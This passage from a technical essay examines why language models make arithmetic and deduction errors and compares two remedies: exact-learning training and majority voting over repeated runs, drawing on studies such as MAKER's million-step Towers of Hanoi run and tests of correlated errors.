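| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) | 19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) | 32.0 | 115 of 650 (17.7%) |
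| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) | 23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) | 1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

In one GSM8K problem, Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. She therefore teaches 33 classes a week and earns $7,425. Qwen2.5 answered correctly, but Qwen3 answered $2,925, which is the income from 13 classes. The newer model may have counted one weekday instead of five.

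These models have only seven to nine billion parameters (weights) and answered without a separate reasoning phase, so the percentages may not hold for the largest current models. Mistral v0.2 solved few of the MATH problems to begin with, and it may have got some of those right by luck. The updates were also whole new versions, and a repair aimed at one particular error might change fewer other answers.

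*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when an update brought a smaller overall gain. Mistral's result on MATH fits this pattern, but the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, which had both the smallest gain on GSM8K and the fewest flips, doesn't. The size of the gain therefore doesn't reliably predict how many right answers an update will make wrong.

It is also hard to predict which correct answers an update will turn wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence in an answer predicts this. On a scale where 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect prediction, it scored between 0.54 and 0.70 on the two mathematical tests. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, using the new model's confidence to pick those questions caught 40% of the flips on GSM8K. Changes to training can also reduce flips. *Backward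 Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* reports that blending the old and new weights cut negative flips by up to a factor of three, but did not eliminate them.

Updates to ordinary software can also break things. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the compiler LLVM produced wrong code in about 0.17% of cases in version 2.2, 7.5% in version 2.4 and 0.18% in version 2.5. But a programmer can look for the changed lines that caused a failure and often undo them while keeping the rest of the update. A developer can restore a model's old weights, but has no comparable way to find and undo only the part of a weight change that made it get Judy's problem wrong.

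### Written procedures and fitted ones

The two kinds of error differ mainly in where the procedure came from. A person wrote the line that calculated the midpoint and meant it to give the average, whereas training produced the weights that gave "103" too high a score.

| | Software bug | Error of a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specification? | Usually, though it may be incomplete or exist only in the programmer's head | For sums and deductions, yes; for most other text, no |
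| Can anyone locate the cause? | Usually in particular lines, sometimes after weeks of work | Not in a line of code, since the cause is spread over many weights |
| Does a repair hold? | Yes, if it is correct and nobody undoes it | Often, but later training can bring the error back |
| Does a repair disturb other behaviour? | Sometimes, and engineers can trace the effect through the code | Often, and it is hard to predict where |
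| Can anyone prove there are no errors? | For some programs, given a specification and assumptions about the machine | Only for limited properties, mostly of small networks |

A programmer who writes a multiplication routine works out steps that should be right for every pair of numbers, even if one step turns out to fail beyond some limit, as with the midpoint. Nobody works out such steps for a learned model. Developers can train it on as many correct examples from a calculator as they like, but it will multiply other pairs correctly only if the fitted function extends correctly to them.

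## The view that exact answers need a different kind of training

Whether a learned model multiplies unfamiliar numbers correctly depends partly on what its training rewards. Standard training lowers the average error, which can be very low even when the model gets some products wrong. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) blame this focus on average error for the failures of AI systems at simple deductions. They argue that every step of a deduction has to be correct, and they want training to aim for correct answers on every valid input.

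Proponents of this view want a different kind of training for tasks such as arithmetic and deduction, where rules define the right answer, but not for tasks such as speech recognition, where only examples define it.

### Average error and worst-case error

Let the loss ℓ(*x*, θ) be 0 if a model with weights θ answers input *x* correctly and 1 if it doesn't. Statistical learning tries to minimise the expected loss,

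*L*(θ) = E[ℓ(*x*, θ)], with *x* drawn at random from some distribution.

Developers can't calculate this directly, so they minimise the average loss on a large sample of examples. Exact learning, a term that comes from the computer scientist Dana Angluin, tries to minimise the largest loss on any input,

*L*ₘₐₓ(θ) = max ℓ(*x*, θ), taken over all valid *x*.

Suppose a model errs on 5,000 of 10,000 equally likely inputs. Its average error is 0.5, and its worst-case error is 1. Correcting 4,999 of those errors would reduce the average error to 0.0001 but leave the worst-case error at 1. Worst-case error is therefore a poor guide for training by small adjustments.

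The average error also depends on which questions a user asks. If the one wrong answer is to 127 × 82, and a shop sells 82 items at 127 yen each every morning, the shop's error rate will be much higher than 0.0001. György and colleagues point out that the worst-case error equals the highest average error that any distribution of inputs can produce. A model with a worst-case error of 0 would therefore be right for every user.

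### What random examples can leave out

A statistical shortcut is a rule that works on inputs like the training examples but isn't the intended rule. Zhang and colleagues' logic models relied on such shortcuts and fell to chance level on problems generated differently from their training examples. György and colleagues define a shortcut by its result, which is a loss far above the best possible. For yes-or-no answers, that means the model does as badly as guessing. They use a very simple type of model to show that some shortcuts are unavoidable.

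The model is a linear classifier that takes a string of binary digits as input. It multiplies each digit by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 0. If the string contains two numbers of equal length, then with suitable weights and a constant of 0, the total is the first number minus the second, so the output is 1 when the first number is at least as large as the second. Changing the constant to −1 makes the output 1 only when the first number is larger. These two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. For 101 and 011, which are 5 and 3, the totals are 2 and 1, so both rules give 1.

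A learner sees randomly chosen pairs of numbers with the correct outputs and has to find the rule. If the numbers have 32 binary digits, a tie occurs on average once in 2³² pairs, or about 4.3 billion. Until one appears, the examples are the same under both rules, so the learner will make the same guess in both cases and be wrong in one of them. After 2.1 billion examples, the chance that no tie has appeared is more than half. Any learner must therefore fail at least a quarter of the time on at least one of the rules. Each digit added to both numbers doubles the number of examples needed.

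Reaching a low average error takes far fewer examples. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, and it about doubles each time the error is halved. A model that mistakenly learned the larger-than rule would get only one in 4.3 billion random pairs wrong, but it would get every tie wrong.

The argument so far does not establish anything about a particular learner, because a program that always returned the at-least rule, whatever the examples, would be right about that rule without any data. György and colleagues extend the argument to symmetric learners, for which changing all the examples in a certain way changes the learned rule in the same way. A standard fully connected network that starts from random weights has two such symmetries. Rearranging the input digits in every example makes the network learn the same rule for the rearranged digits, and reversing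 every output makes it learn the opposite rule.

Swapping the two numbers turns "the first is at least as large" into "the second is at least as large". Reversing the outputs then gives "the second is smaller", which is the larger-than rule. The network must therefore learn both rules equally well. Since it fails at least a quarter of the time on one, it fails at least that often on both.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, don't treat all positions alike, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. But a transformer with random starting weights has no bias toward the token 0 or the token 1, and exchanging those tokens reverses which of the two numbers is larger, just as swapping the numbers does. A similar lower bound therefore holds for transformers trained from scratch on this task.

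The result doesn't apply to a finished language model. Ordinary text uses 0 and 1 very differently, so training on it removes the symmetry between them, and a user can say in the question whether ties count. Developers can also add ties to the training examples. The result does show that a huge random sample and a tiny average error don't guarantee that a model has learned the right rule. It doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.2 or any other language model errs.

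Next-token training also keeps raising the probability of the right answer even when the model already answers everything correctly, so the weights keep changing. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly. Ordinary training on examples of that problem could destroy the solution.

### The remedies and what they require

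In the comparison problem, choosing the examples well greatly reduces the number needed. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on *d* binary digits, some set of at most 2*d* + 2 examples is enough for a maximum-margin classifier, a learner that places the boundary as far as possible from the examples on both sides. For two 32-digit binary numbers, that is 130 examples instead of billions. But the right set depends on the rule and the learner. The researchers expect a general-purpose network to do badly with so few examples, and finding the smallest sufficient set for a powerful learner may not be feasible.

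Another remedy is to let the learner ask questions. In Angluin's version, the learner proposes a rule and, if the rule is wrong, a teacher replies with an input on which it fails. If the learner proposed the larger-than rule when the at-least rule was correct, the teacher would immediately reply with a tie, the only case in which the two rules differ. Developers can also restrict the network, for example by building it so that it always gives the same answer to *a* + *b* and *b* + *a*.

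The remedy closest to current practice is to train models on written steps. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic problems with every deduction written out. It solved all the test problems of the same kind and 99.9% of problems generated by another method, doing much better than a model trained only on answers. But it still made some errors, even on a task with 150 basic statements and unambiguous wording.

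All of these remedies work better when someone already knows the correct rule. Everyone knows the rule for addition, and a programmer can write it down in a few lines. The case for a learned model is that people ask questions in ordinary language, so some part of the system has to learn what they mean.

### Objections to the demand for exactness

György and colleagues accept that existing methods might succeed without a change of goal. If developers keep finding failures, adding examples and retraining, they might eventually produce a sufficient set of examples by accident, or at least remove every mistake that matters. But the researchers argue that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could be catastrophic, and that AI systems are getting more freedom to act. This is a good reason to want very low error rates in dangerous uses, but it doesn't show that the rate must be zero. ByteDance's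 chips had about one silent fault per 1.9 million GPU-hours, and once a model errs much less often than its hardware, removing its last errors achieves little.

Their stronger point is that researchers keep finding new failures of the same kind. Sato's results from January 2026, half a year after the paper, fit this pattern, although they came from a model with written reasoning switched off.

A harder objection is that nobody could tell whether exact training had worked, since a model, like an arithmetic circuit, has far too many possible inputs to test. The researchers suggest formal verification and tests designed to make the model fail, and add that exactness is a useful goal even when nobody can confirm that a model has reached it. This last reply is weak, because if a user can't distinguish an exact model from one that fails once in four billion pairs, its exactness gives the user no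 extra reason to trust it. The goal is useful mainly if it leads to models that somebody can verify.

Some engineers would avoid the problem by having a model translate the question into formal language and an ordinary program do the deduction. György and colleagues object that the translation would then have to be flawless, and cite a system that translated 76% of familiar statements correctly and 46% of unfamiliar ones. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own proposal, because an exactly trained model would still have to understand the question, and ordinary language often has no single correct reading.

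People also make mistakes, but few would trust a long hand calculation without a check, and calculators became popular because they don't make those mistakes. A shopping list or a restaurant tip rarely requires exactness, but small error rates add up over a long calculation. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a calculation with 10,000 steps has only a 37% chance of containing no errors.

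Almost everybody would be satisfied with correct sums for all whole numbers of up to 20 digits, and nobody needs exactness at every length. But even the 20-digit guarantee would require a proof, because it covers about 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers, too many to test individually.

### Networks with the algorithm built in

A neural network can calculate exactly if somebody chooses its weights for that purpose. *Loom* (2026) mentions a transformer that carries out SUBLEQ, an instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ alone is enough to write any program. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that build a processor into Qwen3.5-4B, a published language model. These weights come from a person or a compiler, so they resemble ordinary software more than learned behaviour.

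In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos set up a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, so a qualifying network could still get one sum in a hundred wrong. The contest separates trained weights from hand-coded ones, because hand-coded weights prove that a network can represent addition but not that training would find a way to do it.

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, tried both approaches with the same design. Their network evaluates logical expressions, such as ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)). On each pass it counts parentheses to find the most deeply nested parts and replaces only those with their values. The example becomes (1 AND 1) after one pass and 1 after two. The researchers chose 280 parameters by hand and proved that the network evaluates any fully parenthesised expression correctly.

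They then trained networks of this design from random weights on expressions nested one or two levels deep. In nine of ten runs on logical expressions, the network fit the training data exactly. Those networks answered every test question correctly at depths from 3 to 30, with 100 questions at each depth. The design also worked for arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. On that task, ordinary transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly scored up to 100% at depth 2 but 10% to 23% at depth 3, where guessing gives 10%.

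The proof covers only the hand-chosen weights, and the evidence for the trained ones comes only from tests. The design also needs parentheses to show the order of operations, and Ito and colleagues say it doesn't directly support long addition with carrying.

### A proof about training

In *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) proved a result about the training itself, using examples that are single steps of an algorithm rather than complete sums. For binary addition, one step might be "if both digits in this column are 1, write 0 and carry 1". The network applies such steps in a loop, and after each pass an ordinary rule rounds its outputs to 0 or 1. Learning to add two 10-digit binary numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) possible pairs.

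The proof concerns two-layer networks whose width approaches infinity. In that limit, mathematicians can calculate the average output of many trained networks without training any. The steps that match the current digits push each output towards the right value, while some other steps push it the wrong way. For addition, the correct push is stronger as long as fewer than four steps interfere, and at most one ever does. A single network can still deviate from the average, so the method is to train many networks and average their outputs before rounding. With enough networks, this gets every possible sum of the chosen length right with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

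The number of networks needed grows with the square of the number of digits, and longer numbers require new training. Back de Luca and colleagues tested finite networks only on rearranging digits, not on addition or multiplication. Someone also has to write out the steps, so the training data already contain the algorithm. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to graphs, which are sets of linked points, again assuming infinitely wide neural networks and limited memory.

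### Numbers longer than those in training

Someone who has learned to add three-digit numbers can also add thirty-digit numbers, so researchers often test models on inputs longer than those in training. Transformers usually do poorly on these tests without extra help, such as markers that show which digits belong to the same column. On tests of this kind in binary addition, the best transformer variants covered in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reach 64.5%.

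Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, collected some of the best results from transformers with special formatting or written steps:

| Task | Longest numbers in training | Numbers in the test | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% |
| Decimal multiplication | 50 × 3 digits | 100 × 3 digits | 97% |
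| Decimal multiplication | 10 × 10 digits | up to 20 × 15 digits | at least 78.55% (median) |

The Neural GPU, a 2015 non-transformer network, did much better on random inputs. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, it multiplied random 2,000-digit numbers without a mistake in the tests. But other researchers later found that it failed on long carries and on numbers that repeat one digit. Random tests rarely include long carries, because a column in binary addition passes on a carry from the right unchanged only if it contains exactly one 1. That happens half the time, so the chance that 20 given columns all do it is about one in a million. The Neural GPU seems to have learned a rule that works for typical numbers, which is what György and colleagues would expect from training on average error.

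### Proofs for every length

Training a network from examples and proving it correct at every input length would show that exact learning is possible. Two lines of work come close to doing this.

In 2017 Cai, Shin and Song trained a network to add decimal numbers by calling small subprograms, some of which called themselves on the remaining digits. Because each subprogram could face only a limited number of situations, the researchers could check them all and prove that the trained network would add numbers of any length correctly. The training used 200 examples with numbers of up to three digits, but they showed which subprogram to call and when to return from it, so they supplied much of the algorithm's structure.

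Papazov and colleagues gave their networks less information. A small network works on a grid, much as a person might use squared paper. At each step it reads one symbol, writes another and moves. The training examples record what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not the program's internal state, so the network has to learn to remember a carry without being shown how. After training on 250 recorded additions of decimal numbers with at most three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers correctly in every test. Adding two numbers made up entirely of 9s took 50,070,010 steps, all of them correct.

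To get a proof, the researchers ran the trained networks and grouped nearly identical internal states together. This produced a finite table that gives the next symbol, move and state for each situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that the tables for addition and multiplication work for numbers of any length. The researchers checked the proofs, and a separate program verified the entries in the tables.

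The proofs apply to the network itself only if its internal numbers stay within the groups. Tests support this assumption, but the researchers haven't proved it. Someone who wants guaranteed sums would therefore have to use the table instead of the network that produced it.

These results support György and colleagues' claim about what is possible, but they less clearly support the claim that training must abandon average error. Papazov and colleagues changed the network and the kind of example, but they still used gradient descent, the usual method of small weight adjustments, to reduce an average error over examples. They also constructed a false rule for binary addition that matches every possible training example of up to three digits but stops too early on longer numbers. The training data couldn't exclude this rule, yet five of six settings for the larger networks passed the long tests.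 Gradient descent seems to favour rules that extend to longer numbers in this case, but the researchers don't know why or how reliably it does so.

Both projects relied on recorded steps from a known algorithm. A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold shows that no learner can identify every computable function from questions and answers alone, though it doesn't rule out learning addition that way. The proofs also don't extend to language models, because the networks cannot read a question in English, and a language model would have to understand the question before it could use the rule for addition.

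## The view that repetition and voting can remove the errors

People who favour voting accept that a language model will sometimes be wrong and try to remove its errors afterwards. They run the model several times on the same problem and keep the most common answer. If each run is right 90% of the time and the runs err independently, at least two of three runs will be right 97.2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters choose independently between two answers and each voter is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

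### How errors add up over many steps

Voting matters most in long calculations, where even a small error rate is a problem. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps it is about 1 in 22,000.

Critics of this model correctly object that errors need not be independent and that one error need not ruin the result. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives limits on the chance of success that hold without independence, as long as any wrong step spoils the result. The chance is at most that of the least reliable step, and at least 1 minus the sum of all the error rates. For 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable, the chance of success can therefore be anything from 0 to 99.9%. It would be 99.9% if all the errors fell in the same one run out of a thousand, and 0 if every run contained exactly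 one error.

The error rate can also change during a task. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites an experiment in which models became less accurate as a long task went on, partly because mistakes already in the text made further mistakes more likely. In that case, the 37% estimate is too optimistic.

However, rounding may remove a wrong digit, and a model that writes out its steps may correct its own mistake. Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes was one reason Anthropic's tests missed the company's software bugs in 2025. The 37% is a fair estimate only when the steps are alike and every step matters. Long multiplication comes close to this, because a wrong digit in a partial product nearly always makes the final answer wrong.

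### One step per call, with a vote on each

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, accept that many real tasks can be completed despite a few errors, but they chose one that can't, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In tests from mid-2025, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

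The researchers' system, MAKER, sends the model a new request for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk to the next peg, or from the third peg back to the first. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. With two disks, the small one goes to the second peg, then the large one goes to the third, then the small one goes to the third. The strategy works for any even number of disks.

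For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It requests several replies to the same prompt. Each must give the next move and the position after it.
2. It discards any reply that is too long or not in exactly the right format, and requests another.
3. It counts identical replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and puts the winning position into the next prompt.

Discarding rambling or badly formatted replies helps because these faults often accompany confused reasoning. In the experiment, about one in a thousand replies of up to roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in ten longer replies. Using software to repair badly formatted replies, as developers often do, would let more confused answers into this vote.

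Let *p* be the chance that a reply is right, and suppose that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the right answer wins is then

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

To see why, suppose the right answer wins after *n* wrong replies and *n* + *k* right ones. That sequence of replies has probability *p*ⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ. Swapping right and wrong replies gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The second probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ times the first for every *n*, so the total probability of a wrong result is the same multiple of the total probability of a right one. The two totals add up to 1, which gives the formula.

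If *p* is 0.99, then (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, and each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely. For the 20-disk puzzle this gives:

| Required lead *k* | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Expected wrong steps in 1,048,575 | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
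| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96,059,602 | 0.011 | 99% |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 increases the average number of replies per step by a third, from 3.06 to 4.08, and makes success nearly certain instead of unlikely. A task with a thousand times as many steps would need only *k* = 6 for the same reliability. A less accurate model needs many more replies. With *p* = 0.6, a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires a lead of 42 votes and about 210 replies per step.

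The vote also has to come after every step. With *p* = 0.99, only about one run in 23,000 would get all of 1,000 steps right, so two complete solutions would hardly ever agree and there would be no majority. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps in each request.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a separate reasoning phase, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models for a 95% chance of success. They set *k* to 3. By the formula, this gives a 95% chance only if the model errs on fewer than about one step in 270, so gpt-4.1-mini must have been considerably more accurate than the 99% in the table. MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move, using more than three million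 replies.

This is good evidence that voting can keep a very long calculation free of errors. But the researchers had supplied the strategy, the division into steps and a notation that put everything needed for the next request into a few lines. For each request, the model only had to apply two rules to one position. The researchers chose this setup to test whether a model can carry out instructions, not whether it can devise a plan.

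In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, gpt-4.1-mini itself decided how to split up each problem. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers, but only 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Both results were much better than those from a single request.

The long run also showed that errors are not fully independent. In an earlier test, the researchers had run the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two replies in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The researchers found far more such steps when they kept overlong replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies removed some of the double errors but not all. A few steps had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason.

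The worst step was 10,241, which needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the list for the third peg started with 14 and ended with 2. Disk 2 was therefore on top, and the right move was to put it on disk 13, alone on the second peg. But many replies mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto the third peg. The right answer got three votes ahead only after 18 votes, so at least eight of them must have been wrong.

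MAKER may have been lucky here. The wrong replies gave the same move, but some had disk 13 at the start of the new list and others had it at the end, so the program counted them as different answers. Together they had about as many votes as the right answer. If the lists had all matched, the wrong move might have won. Further samples did confirm that the right answer's lead kept growing under the existing counting rule.

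### When the likeliest answer is wrong

Suppose a reply is right with probability 0.4, and the other 60% of replies all give the same wrong answer. In the formula, (1 − *p*)/*p* is now 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With *k* = 3, the chance of a right result is 1/(1 + 1.5³), or about 23%, and with *k* = 10 it is below 2%. More votes make the result worse and also make it look more trustworthy, because the wrong answer wins by a larger margin.

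Voting can work even when most replies are wrong, if the wrong replies disagree with one another. When 40% of replies are right and the rest are spread evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 10% and the right one usually wins. The right answer must therefore be more likely than any particular wrong one, and in a long calculation this has to be true at every step.

Voting probably wouldn't have corrected GPT-5.2's error when it multiplied 127 by 82. Greedy decoding gave the wrong product, 10,314, so repeated greedy runs would all agree on it, and a vote among random draws would most likely favour it too. Current models make both random and systematic errors when they add, and repetition removes only the random ones.

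### Programs and models that fail together

One response is to collect votes from different sources. Engineers tried this decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. Some systems only compare the outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Both methods depend on the programs failing on different inputs.

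Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

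Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

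Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages. A software blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), compares how often at least two programs failed on the same input:

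| Programs | Inputs with two or more failures, if independent | Inputs with two or more failures, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Coding agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| Coding agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| Coding agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The coding agents' programs failed together less often than the students' programs, but in Pascal and Rust they still did so about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. All the programs followed the same specification, which may have caused them to share mistakes. According to Shape of Code, no known published study tests this explanation.

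Programs can fail on the same input without giving the same wrong answer, and sometimes the difference matters a great deal. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 outputs was wrong, so two programs could fail on one input in different ways. The team that tested C compilers with random programs never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which is why its majority vote worked. But the final decision in Knight and Leveson's problem was whether to launch, a yes-or-no question, so all programs that got it wrong gave the same answer.

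In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much language models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

For every two models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always err together. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of independent voters whose share of wrong votes would vary as much. For *n* voters with average correlation *r*, it is

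*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here. Adding a hundred more models with the same correlation would therefore add less than half an effective vote.

A vote among the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the two with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason in writing raised the average correlation to 0.456.

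Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes have been a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity explains only part of the result, because on 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli's study shows that models from different companies can have very similar weaknesses, but it didn't test arithmetic, so it doesn't establish how often they make the same mistake there.

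### The floor under a majority vote

Voting can work even when the number of effective votes is low. Aksu proves, as do Anchan and Sen, that the long-run result depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Suppose that each question has its own error rate and that separate replies to it are otherwise independent. With enough votes, the majority will be right on every question with an error rate below one half and wrong on every question with an error rate above one half. Adding still more votes therefore cannot bring the majority's error rate below the share of questions with error rates above one half.

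Three invented models, each with an average error rate of 5%, show how much this matters:

| Where the model errs | Correlation between runs | Error rate of one run | Error rate after very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time on every question | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 40% of the time on one question in eight, never on the others | 0.37 | 5% | 0% |
| Always on one question in twenty, never on the others | 1 | 5% | 5% |

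In the second row, enough votes would remove every error, even though any number of runs is equivalent to at most 2.7 effective votes, about the same as in Kohli's study. The correlation therefore limits the floor but doesn't determine it. Anchan and Sen consider a step with an error rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12 between replies. If the replies sometimes all copy one shared outcome and are otherwise independent, the floor is 0.7%. Under other patterns with the same error rate and correlation, it could be as low as 0 or as high as 3.1%.

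These calculations treat all wrong answers as the same answer. The floor is lower when the wrong answers differ and the program picks the most common answer, as at step 10,241.

Even a very low rate of errors that voting cannot remove is enough to make a long calculation fail. If the most likely answer is wrong on one step in 100,000, a million-step run will contain about ten such steps and will almost certainly fail, however many votes each step gets.

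### How designers can reduce shared errors

Supporters of voting reply that designers can remove many of the causes of shared errors. For example, discarding suspect replies reduced the double errors in MAKER's run. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that one unfortunate phrasing doesn't affect every reply.

Another way is to check the answer by a different method. For example, a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, which can be used to check 127 × 82. The digits of 127 add up to 10, and so do those of 82, so both numbers leave a remainder of 1 and their product must too. The digits of 10,414 add up to 10, so it leaves the right remainder. Those of 10,314 add up to 9, which leaves no remainder, so that product must be wrong. The check doesn't use the carries in the multiplication, so a model that loses a carry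 may still get the check right. It misses any error that is a multiple of 9, such as the error from swapping two digits.

Reaching a given accuracy can also take far fewer checks than votes. If 55% of answers are right, Aksu estimates that reaching 99.9% by majority vote would take about 1,400 replies. Five checks would be enough if each accepted 80% of right answers and only 20% of wrong ones. But the checks would have to err independently, so shared errors would still be a problem.

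A program can also look at the reasoning behind the votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that arranges several written solutions as a tree, which branches where they first disagree. Another model then compares the next few steps on each branch, instead of counting how many solutions took it. On school-level word problems where the majority was wrong but at least one solution was right, this method found the right answer 65% of the time. The models were small, and accuracy across all the word problems rose by only three to six percentage points, to about 88%. The method can't help when every solution contains the same mistake.

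Splitting a calculation into smaller steps is probably the most powerful remedy for arithmetic errors. A model that usually gets 127 × 82 wrong may almost always get 7 × 2 right, and voting can then make each small result very reliable. But splitting a task can also reduce accuracy if the output of one request leaves out something that a later one needs. Anchan and Sen measured this effect on an accounting task, along with the loss of accuracy as a single request grew longer. They predicted that with more than about ten transactions, a fresh request for every five would do better than one long request. The prediction held at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions), though with only one model and one task.

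Voting on small steps therefore suits tasks that can be divided in advance into steps with one definite answer each, where a short note can hold everything the next step needs. Long addition and multiplication qualify, as does evaluating a logical formula from the innermost parentheses outwards. Finding a proof usually doesn't, because nobody knows the steps beforehand. Voting also gives little protection when every run misreads a badly worded question in the same way. An ordinary program can already do most of the tasks that clearly suit voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own puzzle, which they chose as a test of reliability.

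### How to measure whether voting will work

To find out whether voting will work for a task, someone has to run the model many times on the same inputs and record how often the right answer and each wrong answer appear for each input or step. The share of inputs on which a wrong answer is the most common one estimates the floor. Average accuracy can't replace this measurement, since all three models in the invented example have the same average.

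The test also needs a reliable source of right answers and plenty of difficult inputs, such as sums with long carries, which random sampling rarely produces. When the right answer appears about half the time, each input needs many runs. With 100 runs, the standard error is about five percentage points, too large to distinguish a 52% rate from a 48% rate.

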